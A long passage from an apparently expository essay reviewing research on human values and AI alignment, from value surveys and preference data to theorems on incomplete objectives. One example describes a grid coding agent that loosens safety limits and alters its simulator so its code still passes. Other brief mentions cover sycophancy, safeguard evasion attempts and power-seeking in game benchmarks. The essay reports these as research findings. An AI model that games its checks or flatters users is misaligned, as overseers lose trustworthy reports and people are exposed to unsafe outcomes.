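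Eight of the 13 items measure whether the system seems to understand the user, for example whether it "can put itself in my shoes". The other five measure whether its actions reflect what the user wants. A careful self-driving car scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than a risky one on the actions scale, but only 0.2 higher on the understanding scale.

This avoids having to list every value, since a user can object to a decision because of thrift, piety or anything else. But the score doesn't show which value the system got wrong, or whether it got a value wrong at all. In another comparison, an AI travel agent confused London in England with London, Ontario, and ignored the user's wish for a cheap trip. Its score for acting on what the user wanted was almost one standard deviation lower than that of an agent that got both right. Of these two errors, only ignoring the budget might reflect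 the wrong priorities, since confusing the cities is just a mistake.

The split into two scales may also partly come from the wording, because people tend to give similar answers to items worded in the same direction. All eight items about understanding are worded positively, and all five about actions are worded negatively, such as "I reject this system's preferred action." The researchers dropped the one positively worded item originally grouped with the actions because it fitted poorly in the new sample. A version that mixes positive and negative wording within each scale would be a useful check.

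### Values extracted from Claude's conversations

Researchers can also study an AI system's values through its replies to users. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this in *Values in the Wild* at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a language model to remove those that relied mainly on facts, which left 308,210 that called for more subjective judgement.

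Claude then read each conversation and named the values the assistant expressed, in one to four words each. These included values the assistant stated, values its choices implied, and users' values it helped promote. For example, if a user complained that her job didn't suit her and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, Claude might record "personal agency". For users, Claude recorded only the values they stated. To protect privacy, the researchers removed any value that appeared in only a few conversations.

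The researchers identified 3,307 different values for the assistant and 2,483 for users. They grouped the assistant's values by meaning into 266 clusters, then 26, and finally five: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal.

| Value expressed by Claude | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% |
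| Clarity | 16.6% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% |

These five account for nearly a quarter of all the times a value was recorded. Three quarters of the 3,307 values each appeared in fewer than about 125 conversations, or under 0.04%. Some were undesirable, such as "dominance" and "amorality", and helped the researchers find possible attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. A coder using only Rokeach's 36 values would have had no label for amorality.

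Huang and colleagues report that every value on Rokeach's and Schwartz's lists seemed to have an equivalent among Claude's values. Some matches are loose. For instance, they match Schwartz's "stimulation" with intellectual curiosity and humour, though someone can enjoy both without wanting much excitement in life.

Claude often expressed values, such as logical coherence, that few lists of human values include. Huang and colleagues think this makes sense for an assistant that people use for thinking tasks, and that AI may need its own framework. But at least some of these values may be human ones that Schwartz's list covers poorly. Allport and Vernon's 1931 list included a theoretical orientation, the Austrian value words produced an intellectualism factor, and many Finns named intellectual values.

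### What automatic extraction can miss or invent

The figure of 3,307 overstates the number of distinct values because it counts labels. For instance, "clarity" and "clear communication" are separate entries among users' ten most common values. The privacy rule also removed the rarest labels, so readers can't tell from the published list how complete it is, as with the Finnish list.

Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. This is good evidence that Claude didn't often make values up, but it doesn't show how many values Claude overlooked. A reviewer can agree that "clarity" fits a conversation even if Claude missed that the assistant also flattered the user.

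A label can also fit a conversation without describing what the assistant cares about. When a user wants an authentic-sounding advertisement and Claude writes one, "authenticity" may describe the task better than it describes Claude. In about 20% of the supportive conversations where a user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. Huang and colleagues say more research is needed to tell whether this is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

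They also acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in the conversations it labels because its training emphasised helpfulness. The researchers could test this by having another company's model label the same conversations. That model still wouldn't find values that rarely appear because the assistant neglects them. For example, if the assistant never mentions animal welfare when suggesting recipes, neither model can extract that value from the conversations, even though the omission also affects what people eat.

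The filter for subjective conversations is another problem, because truthfulness, the value that PRISM respondents requested most, probably matters most in factual conversations. Still, it makes sense to leave out questions such as what the capital of France is, where an assistant has little room to choose between values.

### Whether a model's questionnaire answers predict its replies

Giving a model a questionnaire takes much less work than reading its conversations, and it might be enough if the model's answers predicted how it treats users. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this on eight openly available models, using Schwartz's 40- and 21-portrait questionnaires.

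The researchers measured behaviour using 104 real questions that people had put to AI systems, advice columnists or strangers online, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a value, such as benevolence, if people's scores on that value had a correlation of at least 0.30 with their ratings of the reply.

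Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and multiplying the probabilities of those in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. Because these products are tiny, the researchers used their logarithms, which they averaged for each value. If a model gave two benevolence replies log-probabilities of −40 and −60, and two power replies −50 and −64, the averages would be −50 and −57, so benevolence would rank above power.

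| Rankings of the ten values | Average correlation | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| 40 portraits and 21 portraits | 0.74 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 40 portraits and likely replies | 0.31 | −0.08 to 0.72 |
| 21 portraits and likely replies | 0.28 | −0.11 to 0.64 |

The two questionnaires agreed fairly well with each other but poorly with the replies. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the replies than on the 40 portraits, and hedonism ranked lower. Most of the other differences varied from model to model, so a researcher couldn't correct the questionnaire scores the same way for every model.

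Song and colleagues think the models recognise what the portraits are about. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored about 0.7 at identifying which value a portrait measured and about 0.1 at doing the same for the replies. A model trained to be helpful and harmless might therefore endorse any portrait about kindness without being any more likely to give kind advice.

When the portraits were reworded to make the values less obvious, the models' ratings became less consistent within each value. The drop was modest and appeared in only five of the eight models, so it could be due to chance. It was much clearer for a personality questionnaire, where consistency fell in all eight.

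The low correlations could also come from a poor measure of behaviour. A reply's probability depends on its length and style as well as its values, and this noise would weaken the correlation with even a good questionnaire. Correcting for length didn't remove the gap. Training models to follow instructions changed their reply scores in similar ways across different models, so the scores aren't pure noise, but they could still partly reflect shared stylistic preferences. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that ready-made replies don't show what a model would write freely.

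When people in the earlier study rated the same replies, their questionnaire scores did help predict which ones they identified with. This suggests that questionnaire scores and replies are related in people in a way that they mostly aren't in the models. The comparison isn't exact, because the people rated replies rather than writing them.

Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person gave similar results. Song and colleagues told models to be, for example, over 80, left-wing or female, and compared the changes in the models' scores with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the match averaged 0.60 for the 40 portraits and −0.03 for the replies. So even when a model answers a values survey as an 80-year-old would, its advice apparently may not match what an 80-year-old would give.

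*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) raises a related problem for researchers who want to replace survey respondents with models. It compares 263 Lithuanians' answers to a psychology questionnaire with about 65,000 questionnaires that 37 models filled in as if they were particular respondents. Measures of internal consistency, including alpha, were higher for the models than the human data warranted. Even when the models gave each answer about as often as people did, the answers had a different underlying structure. Researchers therefore can't take a high alpha as evidence that a model has human-like traits.

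*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about tests of sexism, racism and morality. A model that scores low on a sexism test may still discriminate in practice, and someone who trusted the test might deploy it. The article recommends testing models on tasks close to real use, while still using a theory to make sure the tasks cover the subject. Hegemann and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that found discrepancies between the values models state and the actions they choose.

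Testing models on realistic tasks addresses the difference between what a model answers and what it does, but it doesn't add missing values to the list. Song and colleagues scored the replies on Schwartz's ten value types and five personality traits, with no separate score for truthfulness, so a model that invented facts in every reply could still have an ordinary value profile.

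## What happens when an AI system is trained towards an incomplete list?

Leaving truthfulness out of the values a developer trains a model towards can be worse than leaving it out of a questionnaire, because the model may learn to sacrifice truthfulness for the values on the list. Leaving it out of a questionnaire makes the model's value profile less informative but doesn't change the model.

### When an objective names only some of what people value

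Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A designer gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, increasing any attribute uses more resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot then changes the world step by step to maximize its objective, and nobody intervenes.

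Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The owners name only the first two in the objective, because the others are harder to measure. When the researchers simulated this, the total value to the owners rose at first, then levelled off and fell. This happened whichever two of the four attributes the objective named.

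Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. Suppose the content's diversity were still above its minimum. The robot could reduce it slightly, which would free some of the users' limited attention, and use that attention to earn more revenue. This would raise its score, because the objective includes revenue but not diversity. The robot can repeat this step, so the state isn't final until diversity reaches its minimum.

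That may not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which the robot will eventually bring the person's overall utility down to any given level, however low, or below it. Provided that an unnamed attribute can fall far enough, this happens with every incomplete objective if and only if, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, this condition means that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. It tends to hold when there are diminishing returns, so that the more people have of something, the less they gain by spending more on it.

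### Thirty units and three values

Suppose an AI system divides 30 units of a town's budget between schools (x), parks (y) and clean water (z), and the town's utility is

√x + √y + √z

Each extra unit adds less than the one before, so an even split is best. If the system's objective includes schools, parks and water, it spends 10 on each and the town's utility is about 9.49. If the objective leaves out water, the system spends 15 each on schools and parks and nothing on water, and utility is about 7.75.

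The system might still do some good on the way there. The table starts from a town that spends most of its budget on water.

| Schools | Parks | Water | System's score (√x + √y) | Town's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 4.00 | 8.69 |
| 7 | 7 | 16 | 5.29 | 9.29 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.32 | 9.49 |
| 13 | 13 | 4 | 7.21 | 9.21 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

The system's score rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the score wouldn't notice that the town had been losing out since the third row.

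The square roots limit the loss, because a town without water still gets its full benefit from schools and parks. If utility is instead ln x + ln y + ln z, it falls without limit as water approaches zero. The best split is again 10 each, with a utility of 6.91. Cutting water from 0.01 units to 0.0001 would raise the system's score by less than 0.001 and lower the town's utility by about 4.6.

### Which omissions matter most

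The harm from an omission also depends on how much people care about what is missing. If water counted for a tenth as much in the square-root example, the town would lose only 0.02 by leaving it out. If water counted twice as much as in the original example, the loss would be 5.67. A list that lacks ten minor values could therefore be a safer target than a list that lacks one vital value.

The share of people who name a value in a survey is a poor guide to how much harm it would do to leave that value out of a training target, since many people don't think of clean water until the supply fails. Rokeach's group dropped some values because nearly everyone ranked them very high, and those may be the most dangerous ones to leave out.

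Even a complete list can lead to a bad outcome if the system weighs the values wrongly. Suppose the town's system maximises x + 0.99y + 0.99z. This objective includes all three goods with nearly equal weights, but it ignores diminishing returns, so the system will spend all 30 units on schools, where each unit scores slightly more. The town's utility is then √30, or 5.48, which is worse than when the objective left out water.

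*When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, a summary of work by Leo Cymbalista, Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and a colleague at Dovetail Research, gives a general version of this result. In some outcomes, no value can be increased without reducing another. Even for the worst of these outcomes, there is an objective that rewards every value on the list and still leads there, or at least arbitrarily close to it. In the post's example, a restaurant's AI system has an objective that rewards both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served, but it gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The theorem shows that such objectives exist, but the post notes that it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

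### Competition, strong optimisation and no correction

The robot drains an unnamed attribute to free resources for a named one. If the town's water came from a spring that took no resources to supply, leaving water out of the objective would do no harm. The robot would even protect the water supply if schools had to close without it. In the published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a referee for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS thought the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work".

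Schwartz's circle places values that support each other side by side and conflicting values opposite each other. If the same pattern holds for the values an AI system can promote together, an unlisted value is at greater risk when it sits opposite the listed ones than when it sits next to them. For instance, a system that pursues achievement and power might erode benevolence, while one that pursues benevolence might serve friendship quite well even if friendship isn't on its list.

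The theorem also assumes that the robot never stops optimising. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how the danger grows with a system's abilities when its objective is fixed and scores outcomes rather than actions. In the paper's example, a coding agent for an electricity grid has to reduce outages and pass safety simulations. Most outages occur because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety limits and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent acting at random would probably never get its changes accepted.

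They also calculate a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most attainable single outcome if it tried, and D gets larger as safe outcomes get rarer. If D were 4 bits and p were one in a million, the objective would need at least 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far higher, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes. A list of ten value types, with a line of explanation for each, takes up a few thousand bits.

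But this result assumes that when the system learns how good one outcome is, it learns nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that are equally good, but the system still can't generalise from one group to another. People generalise about values all the time. A child who learns that it is wrong to steal a bicycle doesn't need a separate lesson about stealing scooters. So the formula probably overstates how much a developer would have to specify.

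Marklund and colleagues also prove that even an objective with very little information can be useful if it is well chosen and the system optimises it only weakly, as in the first rows of the town's table. Developers often stop training early or keep a language model close to its original version. Companies typically deploy models with frozen parameters, and Marklund and colleagues note that such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything while people use it. It is an open question whether it might behave as if it were.

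### Limiting side effects and updating the objective

A developer who can't write a complete objective could tell the system not to change anything the objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system can do this, and its objective values the named attributes as the person does, any gain in its score is also a gain for the person. In the town that starts at 4, 4 and 22, the system would have to keep water at 22. Utility would stay at 8.69, which is better than 7.75 but worse than the 9.49 the town could reach.

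The system would need a way to identify what to leave alone, which is hard if nobody has listed it. Keeping things constant can also be the wrong goal. Another NeurIPS referee pointed out that a system told to keep a growing tree at the same height would have to keep cutting it.

The other remedy is to update the objective as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds for each extra unit of resources. When the town spends 4 units on schools and 22 on water, schools have a sensitivity of 0.25 and water has 0.11, so an objective that names schools and parks works for now. When all three get 10 units, their sensitivities are equal and the developer should stop the system. If she waits until water is down to 4 units, water is the most sensitive and she should name it instead.

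This works only if the system doesn't waste what it takes from other attributes and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Combining the two remedies can lead to the best possible outcome. In each round, the developer names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system keeps the rest constant. The town would first even out schools and water at 13 each, then parks and one of the others at 8.5 each, and so on towards 10 for all three.

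However, the developer has to know the sensitivities. The referee who raised the growing tree objected that the developer can calculate them only if she knows the person's full utility function, and then she could give that function to the system. This is a serious problem for the proof. In practice, the developer might do well enough by listening to complaints, since residents would report a dry tap without knowing any utility function. But complaints don't help if the harm is hard to notice or undo.

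### AI objectives as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. A farmer's contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that AI objectives have gaps for many of the same reasons. Designers can't think of every situation, covering more situations takes time and money, and some things are too hard to describe or measure. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

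Contracts work despite their gaps because people don't read them in isolation. Suppose someone is paid for each box she carries across a room, and there is a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because breaking it would get her into trouble or make her feel guilty. A robot with the same contract as its objective would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need to predict what a community would consider wrong and count it as a cost. They think developers can't write the community's norms into the system, just as nobody can write a complete contract. For instance, people wouldn't mind a broken vase if the boxes held urgent medical supplies, unless the vase were sacred.

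Research on contracts also suggests that rewarding part of what matters can be worse than rewarding none of it. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, training an AI system hard on the few values a developer can measure might make it worse overall if it already behaves fairly well.

### Could losing one value ruin everything?

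Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". One of his examples is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, and so might replay a single excellent experience forever. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities he considers most important, and says losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value. He doesn't claim that every omission would be this bad.

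*Complexity of value*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, compares training an AI system towards an incomplete list of values to dialing a ten-digit phone number with one digit wrong. Getting the other nine digits right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your friend.

The analogy fits some ways of combining values better than others. If the town's utility were x × y × z, an even split would give 1,000 and leaving out water would give 0, however good the schools were. Adding logarithms ranks the options the same way as multiplying, but adding square roots doesn't. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for values that everything else depends on. Consciousness is a plausible example, because nobody could enjoy anything without it, but thrift and politeness are much less plausible.

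Boredom may be a weaker example than it seems. A system with almost any difficult goal has to explore and stop repeating what doesn't work, so it might develop something like boredom without anyone listing it. But if the system avoids repetition only when repetition is inefficient, it could still give people endlessly repetitive lives.

A more general reply is that developers don't have to list human values at all, because a system trained on human language learns much that no list contains. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) distinguishes between writing values into a system explicitly and letting it learn them from patterns in data. A model trained on millions of novels and arguments has processed many descriptions of boredom, and it would probably have learned why someone carrying boxes should avoid a vase. Claude's replies also expressed values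 that few lists of human values include.

This reply weakens the claim that developers must specify every value themselves. Tzeng and Dignum's examples also show that a listed value does little on its own to settle which position a person should take. One person can defend a polluting factory because it brings jobs to the community, and another can oppose it because it harms the community, both appealing to the same abstract value.

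But Song and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn about a value without acting on it. Further training towards a narrow objective could also weaken what a model learned from language, although keeping the model close to its original version should limit the damage.

### Training language models on survey answers

Researchers have tried using Schwartz's ten value types directly as a training signal. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) wrote 594 statements about the types, such as one for achievement about aiming high and working to get there. They combined the statements with differently worded instructions to make 16,000 survey questions and recorded how three small, openly available language models answered them on a scale from 1 to 6.

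They then trained a separate version of each model for each value. In the security version, for example, the correct answer to every question about security was 1, while the correct answers for the other nine values were the model's earlier ratings. On statements the models hadn't seen in training, ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average. Ratings of the other values changed by only 0.2 to 0.6.

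To see whether the training affected more than survey answers, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the writer.

The researchers measured how far the verdict probabilities moved in the expected direction. A shift of one percentage point from the verdict that favours the value to the opposite verdict counts as a gain of 2. The table shows the gains for the seven values with enough posts.

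| Value lowered in training | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |

Five of the seven values had clear effects in all three models. Conformity had none in the expected direction, even though the models' survey ratings of it fell. Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording was the cause, because most conformity statements described following rules or holding back rather than doing something. When they rewrote these statements to sound more active, the gain became positive in all three models. Rewriting the universalism statements to sound less active changed Qwen's gain from 14.6 to −11.8. So the effect of training on a value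 depends on how its statements are worded as well as on whether the value is on the list.

Training the models to rate a value at 6 had much weaker effects than training them to rate it at 1, probably because they already rated most values highly. This makes the method less useful to developers, who would usually want to strengthen good values.

Nie and colleagues also tested some of the models on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that reward players for reaching goals and record how much harm they do. Models trained to value achievement less scored 3 to 10 points lower in the games and committed fewer violations. Training models to value power less had mixed results, and LLaMA's score for gaining power rose by 5.5. Nie and colleagues point out that their statements about power describe legitimate authority, wealth and recognition, which aren't quite what the games measure.

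Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled each Reddit post with the value it involved and the verdict that value favoured. Two people checked the labels on 290 posts and mostly found them reasonable, with average scores of 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5. But Reddit users don't represent the wider population, and the models chose between fixed verdicts or actions instead of writing their own advice.

The experiment shows that training on survey answers can change how models judge situations the survey never mentioned. It doesn't test Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because the training was brief and lowered a value that was on the list. The only other values checked were the rest of Schwartz's ten types, so the survey ratings wouldn't have shown it if the training had also made a model less truthful.

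## Can target values for AI be elicited without a fixed list?

Developers more often train language models on comparisons than on value surveys. They show people two or more responses to the same prompt, ask which is best, and train the model to give more responses like the ones people chose. This method doesn't require a list of values, but it can still miss some of them because people can choose only from the responses they are shown. Those responses usually come from AI models that tend to give similar answers.

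### What alignment researchers mean by values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues found in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) that researchers who use such comparisons rarely explain what they mean by values. The team collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four papers with over 1,000 citations each. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Two team members read each one.

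| What the paper did | Share of the 94 papers |
|---|---|
| Neither defined nor described values | 79% |
| Treated values as measurable | 90% |
| Used preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Based values on principles | 9% |
| Named no particular group whose values it meant | 91% |
| Treated values as unchanging | 53% |

The figure for preferences partly reflects how the team chose the papers. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. The 79% is less open to this objection, but it is rough because two readers agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Their kappa was 0.22, which implies they would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance.

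They agreed better on whether a paper treated values as measurable (89% agreement, kappa 0.54). Smart and colleagues used "measurable" to mean that researchers can record values as data with hardly any loss of precision. Some teams that collect preference data may not believe a claim that strong.

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers published up to November 2023. They found that definitions of value alignment varied widely and were often shallow, even though their selection favoured papers that tried to define it.

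A paper doesn't always need to define human values. One of the 94 papers aims to keep a very capable AI researcher from causing a catastrophe, and it states that this doesn't require settling what human values are. That seems reasonable for preventing catastrophes, but a developer who wants a model to give good advice about a family dispute has to make some assumption about what counts as good.

### How a choice between responses can hide a value

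Developers often use people's choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. In the most common version, the chance that someone prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a user writes that she is struggling with a loss, and a response's score is c × clarity + f × faith, where c and f measure how much people care about clear writing and religious comfort. Response A has a clarity of 8 and response B has a clarity of 6. Neither mentions religion, so both have a faith of 0, and their scores differ by 2c whatever f is. A developer could collect a million such comparisons without learning whether people want a religious reply or would resent one.

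*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the responses leave out a value in this way, using two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival", meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression.

The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and picked one of four responses. The researchers had curated three of these. Two leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, and one was balanced between them. The fourth was the standard response of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. In every country, the most common position was near the middle, but many people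 leaned clearly in each direction.

The researchers then let 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. In English, the models' answers leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. The true gap may be smaller, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone picked the standard Llama response, so people who were happy with a typical AI answer counted for less.

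Most preference datasets contain responses that a model generated independently of one another, with some randomness. Zhang and colleagues compared this with asking the model for four responses "that represent diverse values". The table shows how often a set of four included at least one response with a given value.

| Value | Four independent responses | Four responses requested together |
|---|---|---|
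| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

If each independent response has the same chance p of being traditional, the chance of getting at least one traditional response in four is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. Setting this to 15% gives a p of about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 independent responses to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, which is more than people would want to read for one question about travel. Making the model's word choice more random didn't reliably help, because a model can word the same advice in many ways.

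The missing responses also affect what a model can learn. The researchers took prompts from the PRISM survey, had a language model judge which response best fitted a value such as tradition, and trained Llama models on its choices. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the untrained ones only about half the time, as expected by chance. With diverse responses from a single model, they did so around 70 to 90% of the time. The same language model chose the responses and graded the results, so the experiment is better evidence that the set of responses matters than that people would notice the change.

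The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their two dimensions don't cover every way in which people's values differ. The method gives people a wider choice, but it still depends on which values the model includes when prompted for diverse responses. If no response mentions thrift, the comparisons will miss it, just as the faith example missed religion. But people also explained their choice in their own words in 44% of the comparisons, and these explanations can contain values that none of the responses expressed.

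### Whether preferences are the right target

A better set of responses wouldn't satisfy critics who think preferences are the wrong target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the usual approach "preferentist". As Smart and colleagues summarise the critique, this approach assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that matching AI systems to preference data is a sound way to make them safe.

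The first assumption is doubtful because people can make the same choice for different reasons. Suppose a parent asks how to get her ten-year-old son off his computer, and two people prefer the response advising a firm time limit. One cares about obedience and the other about the boy's sleep. Training a model on their choices gives it no information about which reason should guide its advice about a seventeen-year-old who sleeps well and ignores his parents.

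A preference can also rest on a mistake, as it probably did when PRISM users picked the response with the most factual errors. If people form many of their preferences while answering, a single choice may be weak evidence of what they would want after some thought.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want researchers to model how people with limited time and knowledge weigh their values, and to build systems that can reason about whether a preference is justified. This research programme is sensible, but developers can do much less with it today than with a set of comparisons.

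One advantage of comparisons is that people can judge a response much faster than they can explain their values. Half of the contributors to Community Alignment made at least 67 comparisons each. Comparisons also don't require people to recall what matters to them, which business students did badly even for their own internships.

Developers can also check a reward model by testing whether it predicts comparisons held back from training. If it predicts 72% of the choices and people agree with one another about as often, it has probably learned most of what the comparisons can teach it. But the held-back comparisons come from the same narrow set of responses, so a reward model could pass this test without learning anything about faith.

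A developer can train a model on people's preferences while treating their choices as imperfect evidence of their values, just as a psychologist can use a rating of security without believing that security is a number. Smart and colleagues therefore claim more than the evidence supports in arguing that anyone who trains a model this way must assume that values are individual, unchanging and reducible to a single scale. The more serious problem with training on preferences is that many developers have no other evidence to compare the choices with.

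### Turning public comments into principles

A developer can also write down principles for the model to follow instead of inferring values from choices. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model uses a short list of principles to decide which of two responses is better. Developers then train the model on these decisions. The principles are another fixed list, though they can be full sentences instead of single words.

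In Collective Constitutional AI, the public helps write the list. Participants use the online platform Polis to submit statements about how an AI system should behave and to vote on one another's statements. Polis identifies statements supported by groups that otherwise disagree, and developers turn these into principles.

This allows values that no researcher thought of onto the list, but the voting then restricts the list again. The next table shows how, using invented figures for a large group of 800 people and a small group of 200. In this example, a statement's score is the lower of its levels of support in the two groups.

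| The AI should ... | Large group | Small group | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep religion out of its advice | 85% | 20% | 72% | 20% |
| Be fun | 65% | 70% | 66% | 65% |
| Respect religious teaching | 25% | 95% | 39% | 25% |

A simple majority vote would favour keeping religion out. The scoring rule protects the small group from that, but doesn't put the group's own value on the list. Being fun wins because hardly anyone objects to it. The process therefore tends to drop values that divide people.

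Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that statements with wide support also tend to be vague. They list several from the public process, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun." One of the resulting principles is to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Klingefjord and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to pick weak examples, but it is hard to see how a principle like that could settle a disagreement.

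A vague principle has the advantage of not excluding any values. No document can name every value, so developers who write one also have to decide what the model should do about the rest. They could tell it to be wise or to do what suits the context, and rely on what it has learned about these ideas from human writing. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that this could work, but object that nobody could then inspect the model's values or know whether they were the best available or merely average. Developers therefore have to choose how much to leave to the model's judgement, which may cover values missing from the document but is harder to check.

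### Interviews, value cards and moral graphs

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted a target that was open to any value and specific enough to check. They define a value as something people pay attention to, at least partly for its own sake, when making a choice. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the quiet reflects a value, because being open is just a practical requirement.

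Their method, moral graph elicitation, starts with a difficult prompt. The 500 participants, who matched the American population in age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third is a question about what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

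A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked the participant what an AI system should consider when responding. If she replied with a slogan or a rule, it asked what good the rule was meant to protect, when she had lived by it herself, or whom she admired for doing so. It summarised her answers as a "values card" with a title, a short description and a list of things to pay attention to. She could edit the card until it seemed right, and 97% of participants ended up with a card.

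The cards are less ambiguous than single words. In Rokeach's survey, three people who value honesty would all rank the same word, but their cards might differ. One might be about matching one's claims to the evidence, another about noticing how one's words could mislead, and a third about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

The researchers then looked at how the cards relate. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and each participant read three of them and judged whether the person had become wiser. If most people who judged a pair of values said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second. Each arrow applies only in a certain context, such as advising someone in distress. After the researchers merged duplicate cards, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

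To choose the best card for each context, they used PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages. Suppose three cards each have an arrow to card B, B has an arrow to card C, and two other cards each have an arrow to card D. Counting arrows would put B first with three, D second with two and C last with one. In PageRank, every card starts with the same score, say 1, and receives a share, usually 85%, of the score of each card that points to it. B then gets 1 + 3 × 0.85, or 3.55, and D gets 2.70. C gets 1 + 0.85 × 3.55, or 4.02, and comes first.

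The reasoning is that if C is wiser than B, anyone who thinks B is wiser than the three cards below it has indirectly supported C. C therefore wins because of a single arrow, and the wrong card may win if the story behind that arrow was unusually persuasive. The method assumes that such judgements carry over from one step to the next, which the researchers tested only over a short distance.

About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own card had ended up in a fair position. On questions like these, the process scored higher than two Polis discussions that the researchers ran with similar samples. But people may rate a process highly because they enjoyed talking to an attentive chatbot. The ratings also don't show that a model trained on the graph would behave better, and the researchers hadn't yet tested one.

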